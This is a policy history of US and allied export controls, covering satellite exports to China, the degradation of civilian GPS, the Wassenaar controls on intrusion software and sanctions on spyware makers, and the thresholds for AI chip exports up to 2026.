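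## Satellites and satellite navigation: how denial created other suppliers, 1990–2014

In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites and civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption stayed at Commerce, but Congress put satellites back on the munitions list in 1999, after learning that American engineers had helped Chinese rocket makers find out why their launches were failing.

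### The failed launches

The Reagan administration agreed in 1988 to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. The launches were cheap, but advice that made the rockets more reliable might also improve China's missiles. Kan (2003) notes in *China*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, that most Long March rockets used the same booster as China's CSS-4 intercontinental missile.

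Between 1992 and 1996, failed Chinese launches destroyed three American-built satellites. The second was Apstar-2, made by Hughes and lost in January 1995. According to the Pentagon, Hughes spent about six months investigating the failure with Chinese engineers and showed them serious flaws in how they calculated the force of the air on the fairing, the nose section that covers the satellite. One licensing officer at the Commerce Department, which already licensed some satellite exports, approved the investigation report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense departments. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* concluded that the lessons also applied to rockets that carried Chinese military satellites.

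Loral made the third satellite, Intelsat 708, which was lost in February 1996. Insurers then insisted that outsiders review China's investigation, and a Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, chaired a committee of Western engineers that met in California and Beijing. The committee sent its report to China before anyone had asked the State Department for permission. Loral later said that the Chinese had found the fault, a bad solder joint, by themselves. But the committee had suggested two other places in the guidance system where the fault might be, and after further tests the Chinese engineers dropped their first explanation and settled on one of the committee's.

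American agencies disagreed about how much harm the advice had done. A Pentagon office concluded in 1997 that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of Chinese nuclear missiles, while the CIA found no "proliferation concerns". In 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the advice could improve Chinese missiles. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. This suggests that its engineers had learned something about reliability, but it doesn't show how much they learned from Americans. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

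### How one part could control a whole satellite

The *New York Times* revealed a criminal investigation of the two companies in April 1998. The affair was also partisan, because Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democrats in 1996. That May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. The final law dropped the ban but returned control of all commercial satellite exports to the State Department from 15 March 1999.

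It also took away the president's power to move them again. According to the *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (Departments of Defense and State, 2012), satellites and their parts became the only dual-use goods that a statute required officials to control as arms. No other country with a space industry did this.

The change mattered most for parts. The dual-use rules let foreign manufacturers use up to 25 per cent American parts in a product before US controls applied to it, but the arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), have no such allowance. Milbank's *ITAR Reform*, a law firm's guide, explains that any foreign-made item containing an ITAR part itself comes under ITAR. A French company that put one American connector in a satellite therefore needed the US government's permission to send the satellite to another country. If that country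 was China, sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 barred the transfer of any munitions item.

The United States rarely refused to license exports of satellite parts to friendly countries. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licence applications for parts going to 36 of these countries, approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and refused or returned 0.3 per cent. But a European manufacturer couldn't be sure of getting permission to resell a satellite years later, and it had to do the paperwork in any case.

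### The "ITAR-free" satellite

Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, responded with a version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite that supposedly contained no ITAR parts, so a Chinese rocket could launch it without American permission. *China Launches New Communications Satellite* (Choi, 2007) describes the launch of one such satellite, Chinasat 6B. Thales officials said that avoiding American parts added about 6 per cent to a satellite's cost, partly because American suppliers' busy production lines gave them lower unit costs. Launching from China usually saved more than this added cost.

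Thales did not want to build all its satellites this way. Larger orders would have made the substitute parts cheaper, but the suppliers could not have expanded quickly enough to meet demand.

The satellites also turned out to contain controlled American parts. SpaceNews reported that in August 2013 Thales announced that American suppliers had been labelling arms-controlled components as commercial or dual-use since about 2000. One of them, Aeroflex, a maker of radiation-resistant electronics for space, shipped 100 custom chips to France between 2001 and 2003 for Spacebus satellites that were later launched from China. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended, to settle 158 alleged violations, most of which it had disclosed itself. According to SpaceNews, it had relied on Commerce Department guidance about which rules applied, although only the State Department could decide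 that.

Thales discontinued the line. Its "ITAR-free" satellites had replaced some American technology but had also unintentionally brought American technology into China. The State Department said the chips had given China more reliable satellites, which suggests that European suppliers had not fully replaced the most demanding components.

### How much business did American companies lose?

Critics of the 1999 law say that American companies lost much of the world market because of it. Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012) describes their share as "drastically eroded". The law firm Skadden (2014) more cautiously reports that many in the industry blamed the law. In his opinion piece for CEPA, James Lewis adds that smaller American suppliers left the satellite business. He gives no figures, and market share would be hard to interpret anyway, because operators order only about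 twenty large communications satellites in a typical year and one contract can move a country's share by five percentage points.

Telecommunications companies also ordered fewer satellites after their market collapsed in 2000. This can explain why American manufacturers sold fewer satellites, but it doesn't by itself explain why they lost market share, because European manufacturers were hurt too. Exchange rates don't explain the lost share well either, at least not for the whole period, since Thales officials complained in 2007 that the dollar favoured their American competitors.

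European industrial policy is a more serious rival explanation. European governments had been paying for their own rockets and satellites since long before 1999, so some European suppliers would probably have appeared without the American rules, although Lewis says that the European Union subsidised component makers in response to them. American companies also lost Chinese business because of sanctions over missile sales, which were separate from the munitions list and blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001.

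The controls probably reduced American suppliers' sales, though nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of other causes. The best evidence is that Thales and its customers paid extra to avoid American parts and had no other obvious reason to do so. The Defense and State departments, which had no commercial interest in criticising the controls, also concluded that uncertainty about licences had encouraged other countries to develop satellites without American suppliers. Some of the lost sales may have resulted from confusion, since a Bureau of Industry and Security survey found that many space companies that complained about the rules did not understand them.

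### The 2012 review and the partial return

In 2009 Congress asked the two departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list. Their 2012 review concluded that communications satellites without classified components, and less powerful satellites for photographing the Earth, no longer belonged on the list. These satellites could still give a country with little experience in space its first military communications or a way to jam other satellites. But such a country could buy them from other suppliers, and Washington would then know less about what it was building.

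The departments wanted to keep strict control over advice. They argued that talking to American engineers about a failed launch could help a foreign rocket programme more than taking apart an American component. The law was badly suited to this danger. When an American satellite was launched in Russia, the law required officials to monitor the guarding of a specially made table even after the satellite had been moved from it to the rocket. But it did not require them to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

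Congress gave the president back his authority in January 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved many commercial satellites and their parts to the dual-use list. Radiation-resistant chips moved in June 2014 and most of the rest that November. More capable imaging satellites and help with foreign launches stayed on the munitions list. European manufacturers could now generally use the 25 per cent allowance when selling to countries without an American arms embargo.

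Little changed for China, because the 2013 law barred exports of the newly moved satellites and parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, as Wolf (2014) explains in *Space Export Controls Update*. One company asked the Bureau to let foreign satellites with up to 25 per cent American content go to China. The Bureau replied that the law did not allow it, and that it would have kept the limit at zero anyway. A European satellite with even one specially designed American connector therefore still needed an American licence to go to China, and the licence was almost certain to be refused.

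### What China built

The suppliers of the Apstar satellites, a fleet linked to Hong Kong's APT Satellite, changed between the 1990s and 2020. Hughes built Apstar-2 in the 1990s, and Thales built Apstar 6 in the 2000s. The China Academy of Space Technology built Apstar-6D, which a Long March rocket launched in July 2020, according to Xinhua's *China launches new commercial telecommunication satellite* (2020). SpaceNews described Apstar-6D as the first commercial success for an improved version of China's Dongfanghong-4 satellite design. A power failure had disabled one earlier satellite of the improved version, and a rocket failure had destroyed another.

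China wanted its own satellite industry well before Congress acted. In 1993 the academy's president said that Chinese satellites matched Hughes's in capacity but lagged in navigation and stabilisation, and he hoped to sell satellites of world standard by 2000. The American controls later gave Chinese operators fewer alternatives to buying Chinese satellites.

The controls also hurt China's launch business. Kan records no commercial satellite launches there between 2000 and late 2003, so for several years the restrictions helped keep Chinese rockets out of a market they had entered successfully in 1990. Lewis points out that dozens of American experts could inspect China's rockets while it was launching American satellites, and that the United States lost this access when the launches ended.

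### The degraded GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) raised a similar problem, although receivers were easy to buy and the United States controlled the signal. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately disturbed the timing of the civilian signal, which could cause position errors of about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error.

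Civilians also found a way around this. A station at a precisely known position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, so one part of the government was correcting an error that another part had introduced.

Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this possibility alone led Europe to fund its own system (Galileo), Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They see the same fear of being cut off in allied governments that depend on American AI models.

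Fear of denial fits Europe's case best. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, two years after the civilian GPS signal improved, so poor accuracy cannot have been the main reason. They were American allies and could use GPS for free, yet still paid for a system under their own control. But they also wanted contracts for European companies and a share of the growing market for navigation equipment, and fear of denial alone might not have justified the expense.

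China's fear was more practical, because its armed forces could hardly plan a war over Taiwan around a signal that the United States could deny them. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, so it had begun developing the system while the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. But a major military power might have wanted its own system even if the United States had never degraded GPS. The Soviet Union had built GLONASS for its own forces during the Cold War.

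The United States' ability to deny GPS helped to inspire rival systems, and those systems made denial less effective. A receiver that uses several systems can keep working if the United States denies GPS in one region, unless someone jams the other signals too.

### Why buyers pay for an inferior substitute

A buyer who doubts future supply may sensibly pay more for a worse product if the extra cost is less than the probability of denial multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a satellite costs $200 million and avoiding American parts adds 6 per cent, or $12 million. If the United States refused a licence, delays and redesign would cost the operator $120 million, so the substitute is worth buying once the operator thinks the chance of refusal is above 10 per cent. A government that grants almost every licence can still lose customers if a refusal would be expensive enough.

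The first orders then improve the substitute by giving the new supplier money and experience, and larger production runs reduce its unit costs. Governments can speed this up with subsidies or by becoming the main customer, as they did with Galileo and BeiDou. The new supplier remains after the controls are relaxed, so reform may come too late to bring the customers back.

Lewis gives Turkey's drones as another example. Turkey developed its own armed drones, including the Bayraktar, after Washington refused to sell it any, and they were cheaper and faster to build. He expects the same to happen with China's AI chips. But in most of his cases a competitor did emerge, so they cannot show how often denial has this effect.

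The process can stall when money and demand are not enough to produce the missing skill. Lewis generally opposes such controls but counts the designs of military jet engine components among their few successes, which he attributes to controls on the know-how as well as the product. Turbine blades in a modern fighter engine need internal cooling channels and a carefully grown crystal structure to survive gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Engineers can learn a blade's shape and composition by examining it, but not the temperatures, timings and inspection methods that let a factory make thousands without hidden flaws. They learn these through years of failed castings and engine tests. China had strong reasons to make its own fighter engines and plenty of money to do it, yet for decades many of its fighters used Russian ones.

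## Spyware and hacking tools, 2013–2026

In 2013 Western governments began using export controls to keep surveillance software from governments that spied on their critics. They acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had succeeded CoCom in 1996 and had until then dealt with military risks rather than human rights.

### A shared list without a shared licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* names 42 member states. They agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods, and every six months tell one another about certain sales they have made or refused to countries outside the group. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides alone whether to license a sale. CoCom's members could block one another's exceptions, but *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that Wassenaar has no such veto and no joint oversight.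 Changing the lists, however, requires consensus, so any member, including Russia, can stop a change.

China and Israel are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel's absence matters for spyware because several of the best-known makers are Israeli and recruit from the country's military intelligence units. Korzak (2025) reports in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that Israeli law generally follows the Wassenaar lists but has less strict rules on intrusion software.

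### Spyware on dissidents' devices

The Arab uprisings of 2011 exposed a little-known trade in surveillance technology. In 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had sent Bahraini activists emails carrying FinFisher, a spying program sold by the British-German company Gamma. It also traced attacks on critics of the Moroccan and Emirati governments to Hacking Team, a company in Milan. Britain and France drew criticism for letting companies sell surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), each proposed an addition to the dual-use list. The members adopted both in December 2013.

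One entry covered equipment that searches the internet traffic of a whole city or country for particular people. It was narrow and caused little trouble. The other dealt with "intrusion software", which the members defined as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also either take or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program executes outside instructions.

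In 2013 the members controlled the tools used to create, deliver and command intrusion software, along with the know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. For a product like FinFisher, this meant controlling the part that the police use, but not the part that hides on the victim's phone. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement gave two reasons for leaving out the hidden program. Every copy can be different, which makes it hard to describe on a list. And if it were controlled, a dissident who crossed a border with an infected phone might be breaking export law.

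### How the definition caught defenders

People who protect computers use many of the same techniques as people who attack them. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definitions of intrusion software and controlled items put security research at risk. They gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft tool that intercepts running programs so that engineers can monitor or repair them. They thought it fitted both the definition of intrusion software and the entry for tools that help develop it. An official might answer that Detours wasn't designed to evade detection, but a company relying on that reading would bear the legal risk.

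The control on know-how was harder to defend. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's email program. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take over a computer, and explains how it works. The exploit may count as intrusion software, which is not itself controlled, but her explanation may count as controlled technology for developing such software. She could need a licence to warn the company. Business Insider's *Google is furious about proposed changes to US rules on cyberweaponry* also used this example. She could post the same explanation on a public website without a licence, because export law exempts published information, but attackers could then use the flaw before the company fixed it. Security researchers made a related protest over AI models after the American order of June 2026.

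Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning programs designed to send out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This was closer to the purpose of the 2013 entry, since spying requires getting data out, and it would have left most research tools uncontrolled. But whether a program has permission depends on how someone uses it. A seller could describe its spyware as a tool for managing a company's own phones and leave the customer to ignore the permission screen.

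### The American draft and its withdrawal

Most members copied the new entries into their own law with little change, and the European Union's controls applied from the start of 2015. The United States had to write its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published as a draft that May, required a licence for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no exceptions. The draft expressly covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and exploits. It also covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks. Officials would normally refuse a licence for any product that could hide an intruder deep in a system or use a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

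BIS admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked for comments. It received almost 300. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company might need tens of thousands of licences because its engineers discussed flaws across borders in emails, bug reports and meetings. BIS had said information about a flaw and its causes would not be controlled, but Google's lawyers thought some of it would be. Google and the firms that sold testing tools had a commercial interest, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which sold no such products, made a similar complaint. In joint comments with other groups, EFF (2015) supported controls on spyware for repressive governments but asked for a narrower rule.

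European researchers worked under almost the same international text with much less public conflict, which suggests that the American draft's strict licensing terms caused much of the alarm. However, in September 2015 the computer maker HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, and the organiser blamed Japan's version of the rules.

### Eight years from the list to a working rule

The United States abandoned the draft and went back to Wassenaar to change the text itself. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the members agreed on three main changes in December 2017:

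- The controls on equipment and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of broader words about operating and communicating with it.
- The control on know-how no longer applied to reporting a flaw to those who can fix it or to responding to an attack.
- Products that only deliver ordinary software updates were exempt.

The Texan researcher could now send her explanation to Germany. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021 and put it into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed on the entries. A new licence exception lets American companies send the controlled tools to most private customers abroad. It generally excludes government agencies in countries such as China and many private buyers there, though banks, insurers and hospitals can qualify. The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that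 the customer will use the tool to enter a computer system without its owner's permission. As written, that would include police hacking a suspect's phone with a warrant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore began with a list of tools and ended with a rule that depends heavily on the buyer and the purpose. Researchers found this much easier to accept, but it left a great deal uncontrolled. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that the intrusion-software entries do not cover exploits themselves. BIS expected the rule to have little effect.

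### Hacking Team's licence and the firms that moved

In July 2015, while Americans were still commenting on the draft, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files. They showed sales to governments with poor human-rights records, including Sudan and Ethiopia. They also showed that a control achieves little when the licensing government wants the exports to continue. Italian officials had briefly stopped the company's exports in 2014 over human-rights concerns, then gave way after the company lobbied them. Once the European controls applied, Italy gave Hacking Team a "global" licence, which let it sell to many countries without applying separately for each customer.

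The 2013 definition covered Hacking Team's product, as intended, so the company had to ask permission to export it. Italy revoked the global licence in spring 2016 and required separate licences for sales outside the European Union. The company later changed owners and became Memento Labs, which was still selling spyware in 2025.

Governments also buy spyware, so they have reasons to keep its makers in business. Korzak writes that a European Parliament committee found in 2023 that several EU governments had breached EU law in their use of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Officials deciding on an export licence may therefore be judging a company that supplies their own police.

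Companies can also choose which government licenses them. Korzak notes that a firm can avoid a strict licensing authority by moving its offices and operations, which some observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage". The clearest case is Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. Its founder, Tal Dilian, had served in Israeli military intelligence but built the business through companies in Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. After a police investigation in Cyprus, he moved his main operations to Greece, and the Greek government later acknowledged that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Greece and Cyprus apply the same EU control list, so the difference in licensing came from how each government applied it.

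### The case against FinFisher

Germany got a better result. In 2017 a fake website aimed at supporters of a Turkish opposition march offered an app that contained FinFisher's spyware. Two years later four German organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the news site Netzpolitik, filed a criminal complaint. They argued that the company must have built the spyware after the European licence requirement began, and the German government said it had licensed no such exports.

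Police searched offices and homes linked to FinFisher, one of the best-known spyware sellers in Europe, in Germany and Romania in October 2020. The investigation helped to close the company, which filed for insolvency in early 2022 after prosecutors moved to seize its money. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, under a contract worth about €5 million. They alleged that the managers had routed the deal through a Bulgarian company and named the Turkish customs authority as the customer.

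FinFisher was accused of selling without a licence. Without the 2013 entries, the complainants would have had evidence of spying in Turkey but much less to accuse the German exporter of. But the spyware had reached its targets at least three years before the first searches, and licensing officers had not noticed the sale.

### Naming the sellers

In November 2021 BIS put NSO on the Entity List, together with another Israeli company, Candiru, and firms in Singapore and Russia. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said Washington would hold accountable companies whose technology threatened dissidents, officials and others (TRT World, *US adds Israeli spyware company NSO Group to trade blacklist*). NSO replied that its products prevented terrorism and crime.

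BIS didn't have to define intrusion software to list NSO, so the listing posed no threat to a researcher reporting a flaw. It also reached a company based in a country outside Wassenaar. The listing restricted NSO's purchases from America, not its sales of Pegasus, but it made the company a risk for suppliers, lenders and buyers. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. Within weeks of the listing, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. News organisations had published a large investigation of Pegasus in July 2021, so the listing was not the only pressure on Israel.

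The United States later extended this approach. It listed Intellexa companies in 2023, and the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian and others in 2024. Officials also began refusing visas to people involved in spyware abuse. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, changed the fastest. BIS listed it in February 2024 over its sales to Egypt and removed it that October, after Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries.

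All of these measures came after the harm. Citizen Lab identified Pegasus in an attack on an Emirati activist in August 2016, but BIS did not list NSO until more than five years and many further cases later. Action against a named seller depends on someone discovering what it did, which is hard when the product is designed to leave no trace. A licensing rule can in principle stop the first sale, but governments that had such a rule often approved the sale or failed to detect it, which reduced the rule's advantage in timing.

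The named companies could also change their names or owners. Candiru became Saito Tech, and *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that an American firm, Integrity Partners, bought it in April 2025 for $30 million in a deal meant to "bypass US sanctions". A control on a type of tool is harder to escape this way, because the tool needs a licence whatever its maker is called.

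### The market in 2026

The trade has continued despite both kinds of control. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, including investors, suppliers and individuals as well as sellers. Nobody knows how large the market would have become without the controls, but the closure of FinFisher and the damage to NSO suggest that the controls raised the cost of selling to abusive governments.

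American policy has become less consistent. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa in December 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company that an American private equity firm bought later that year. The agency reactivated the contract in 2025, the same year Paragon cut ties with its Italian customers after a scandal over spying on journalists and activists.

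NSO was still on the Entity List in March 2026, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). It had spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, and in November 2025 it announced that David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, would become its chairman. Friedman has said he wants American law enforcement agencies as customers. In September 2026 members of Congress were still asking the Commerce Department to add firms to the list, this time Appin, an Indian company that Techdirt's *entity list* describes as a "hack for hire" business.

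## The rules on AI chips, 2022–2026

A government has fewer places to watch when it controls advanced AI chips than when it controls spyware. The chips come from a handful of companies that depend on some of the most expensive factories ever built, while a spyware company can move abroad with little more than its programmers and their code. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* describes this as the largest change in decades in American policy on technology exports to China.

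The government's reasons were mainly military. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) listed weapon design, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks among the uses of AI models trained on such chips. The same chips run chatbots and shopping sites, and a seller can't tell from an order what the buyer plans to use them for, so the licence requirement covered civilian buyers in China too.

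### Why chips looked like a good control point

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips working together. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and its main American rival is AMD. Neither owns a chip factory, so both send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC has almost 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by IFP, a Washington think tank. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

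This fits Gallagher and colleagues' condition for a hardware chokepoint, that a critical part has few sources. In the 1990s, by contrast, many companies sold fast computers through dealers. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The October 2022 rules applied at two of these points. Controls on chips limit the computing power that Chinese companies can install now, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can make later. The two depend on each other, because a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese factories more customers, and a shortage of equipment keeps the factories from supplying them.

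*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from ITIF, another Washington think tank, argues for keeping the equipment controls and dropping most of the chip controls. It says that cutting American companies off from the Chinese market costs them the revenue they need for research and hands their customers to Huawei. Its preference for equipment controls resembles the position of Bucy's task force, which argued in 1976 that a rival gains more from the means of production than from the product.

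But the equipment controls needed the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, whose rules differed from the American ones. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports a congressional finding that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers legally sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese companies in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The machines make many kinds of chip, so the total overstates what went into AI. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* announced progress on a bill to align the allies' rules with American ones.

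### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed times the bit length of its operations. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can carry out 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

624 × 8 = 4,992

On 16-bit numbers it manages half as many operations, 312 trillion, and the score is the same. Multiplying by the length stops a chip from looking more powerful merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts. The H100, from 2022, reaches 1,979 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers:

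1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 2022 threshold was 4,800, so the A100 exceeded it by 4 per cent and the H100 was more than three times over.

BIS introduced the name TPP in 2023, after exporters complained that the calculation in the 2022 rule could be done in several ways. Like the MTOPS rating for computers, TPP measures peak speed but not how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

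Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. To stay below this threshold, Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had their link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832.

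Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Clusters of ordinary computers had the same weakness in the 1990s. Good programming can make up for some of the lost speed, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a well-known model on a few thousand H800s, using methods that kept the chips computing while data moved between them.

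BIS conceded in October 2023 that chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the test of link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule, and added performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the new measure, a designer could have split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, below the threshold, and a buyer could have ordered four times as many. But each smaller chip would have the same performance density as the full H100, which measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19.4.

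The new rule had two levels for data-centre chips. BIS would normally refuse to license a sale to China if the chip had:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92.

Exporters could ship a weaker group of chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. This group included chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including some in the Middle East, and to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

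Nvidia announced its next chips for China the following month. The most important was the H20, a cut-down H100 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It needed neither a licence nor a notification because the density limit for chips with that TPP was 3.2. If its TPP had been 2,400, the limit would have been 1.6 and the H20 would have exceeded it.

The H20 was far slower than the H100 at training models, but it had fast memory, which matters more for running a trained model. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS restricted this type of memory in 2024. The restriction did not apply to memory packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could legally buy the memory as part of an H20 but not separately.

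ITIF complains that the government punished Nvidia for following the rules. The complaint is partly fair, because a company can't plan products around a limit that changes whenever the company meets it. But BIS had said in 2023 that it wanted to restrict the ability to train advanced models, and Nvidia knew that a chip just below the limit might not stay legal for long.

### Worldwide licences that never took effect

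In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued a rule that would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt. Licences for China, Russia and a few others would normally be refused. Most other countries, about 120 by ITIF's count, could buy chips up to a limit on total computing power, and approved data centres could get a general authorisation. The purpose was to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries.

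The limit on total computing power addressed a weakness of every earlier chip rule. A threshold for a single chip does not restrict how many chips a buyer can have.

ITIF warned that the limits would push countries such as India and Israel towards Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers had little to offer in the short run. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to about 2 per cent by 2027. The risk was greater over ten years than over two, as it had been with the European satellite makers.

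The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which was due to take effect days later. BIS did not formally replace it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, as long as the companies themselves were not Chinese-owned.

### The ban and return of the H20

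The administration was stricter about the H20 at first. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the chip to China now needed a licence. It did this with an "is informed" letter, so the published thresholds did not change. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion, which gives some idea of how much it had expected to sell there legally.

In July the government reversed itself, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip on condition that the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this condition might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the 2018 Act, which forbids fees for export licences. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the deal gave the government a financial reason to grant licences (Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings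 Trump on chips* (2025)). A White House spokesman replied that it could both raise revenue and protect national security.

Moolenaar also proposed a different kind of threshold. In a letter to the commerce secretary, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he argued that officials should compare the H20 with the best chip China could make in large numbers, not with the best American one. The limit would stay just ahead of Chinese capability and rise with it. Goodman and colleagues used similar reasoning in 1995 when they looked for the fastest computer that a hostile country could get anyway.

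The idea works less well for AI chips, because China has too few chips, and the ones it has are less advanced. Moolenaar's own letter estimated that Huawei's main supplier would make 200,000 AI processors in 2025, while American companies planned to install over 14 million. If Nvidia could sell China unlimited numbers of a chip no better than Huawei's, Chinese companies could still have several times as much computing power as they had before.

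### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for giving the US government 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same total processing performance, nearly seven times that of the H20.

BIS carried out the decision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It covers chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had presumed that it would refuse to license such chips for China. It now considers each application separately if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

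- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- total shipments of the model to China will be no more than half of those to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples of each shipment in the United States.

The last condition, testing in the United States, is probably also about money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must be brought into the United States to be tested. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips that meet the same performance thresholds. A tariff on arrival would let the government collect its share without taxing an export.

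Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Two Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, had already written to him in December. They pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*.

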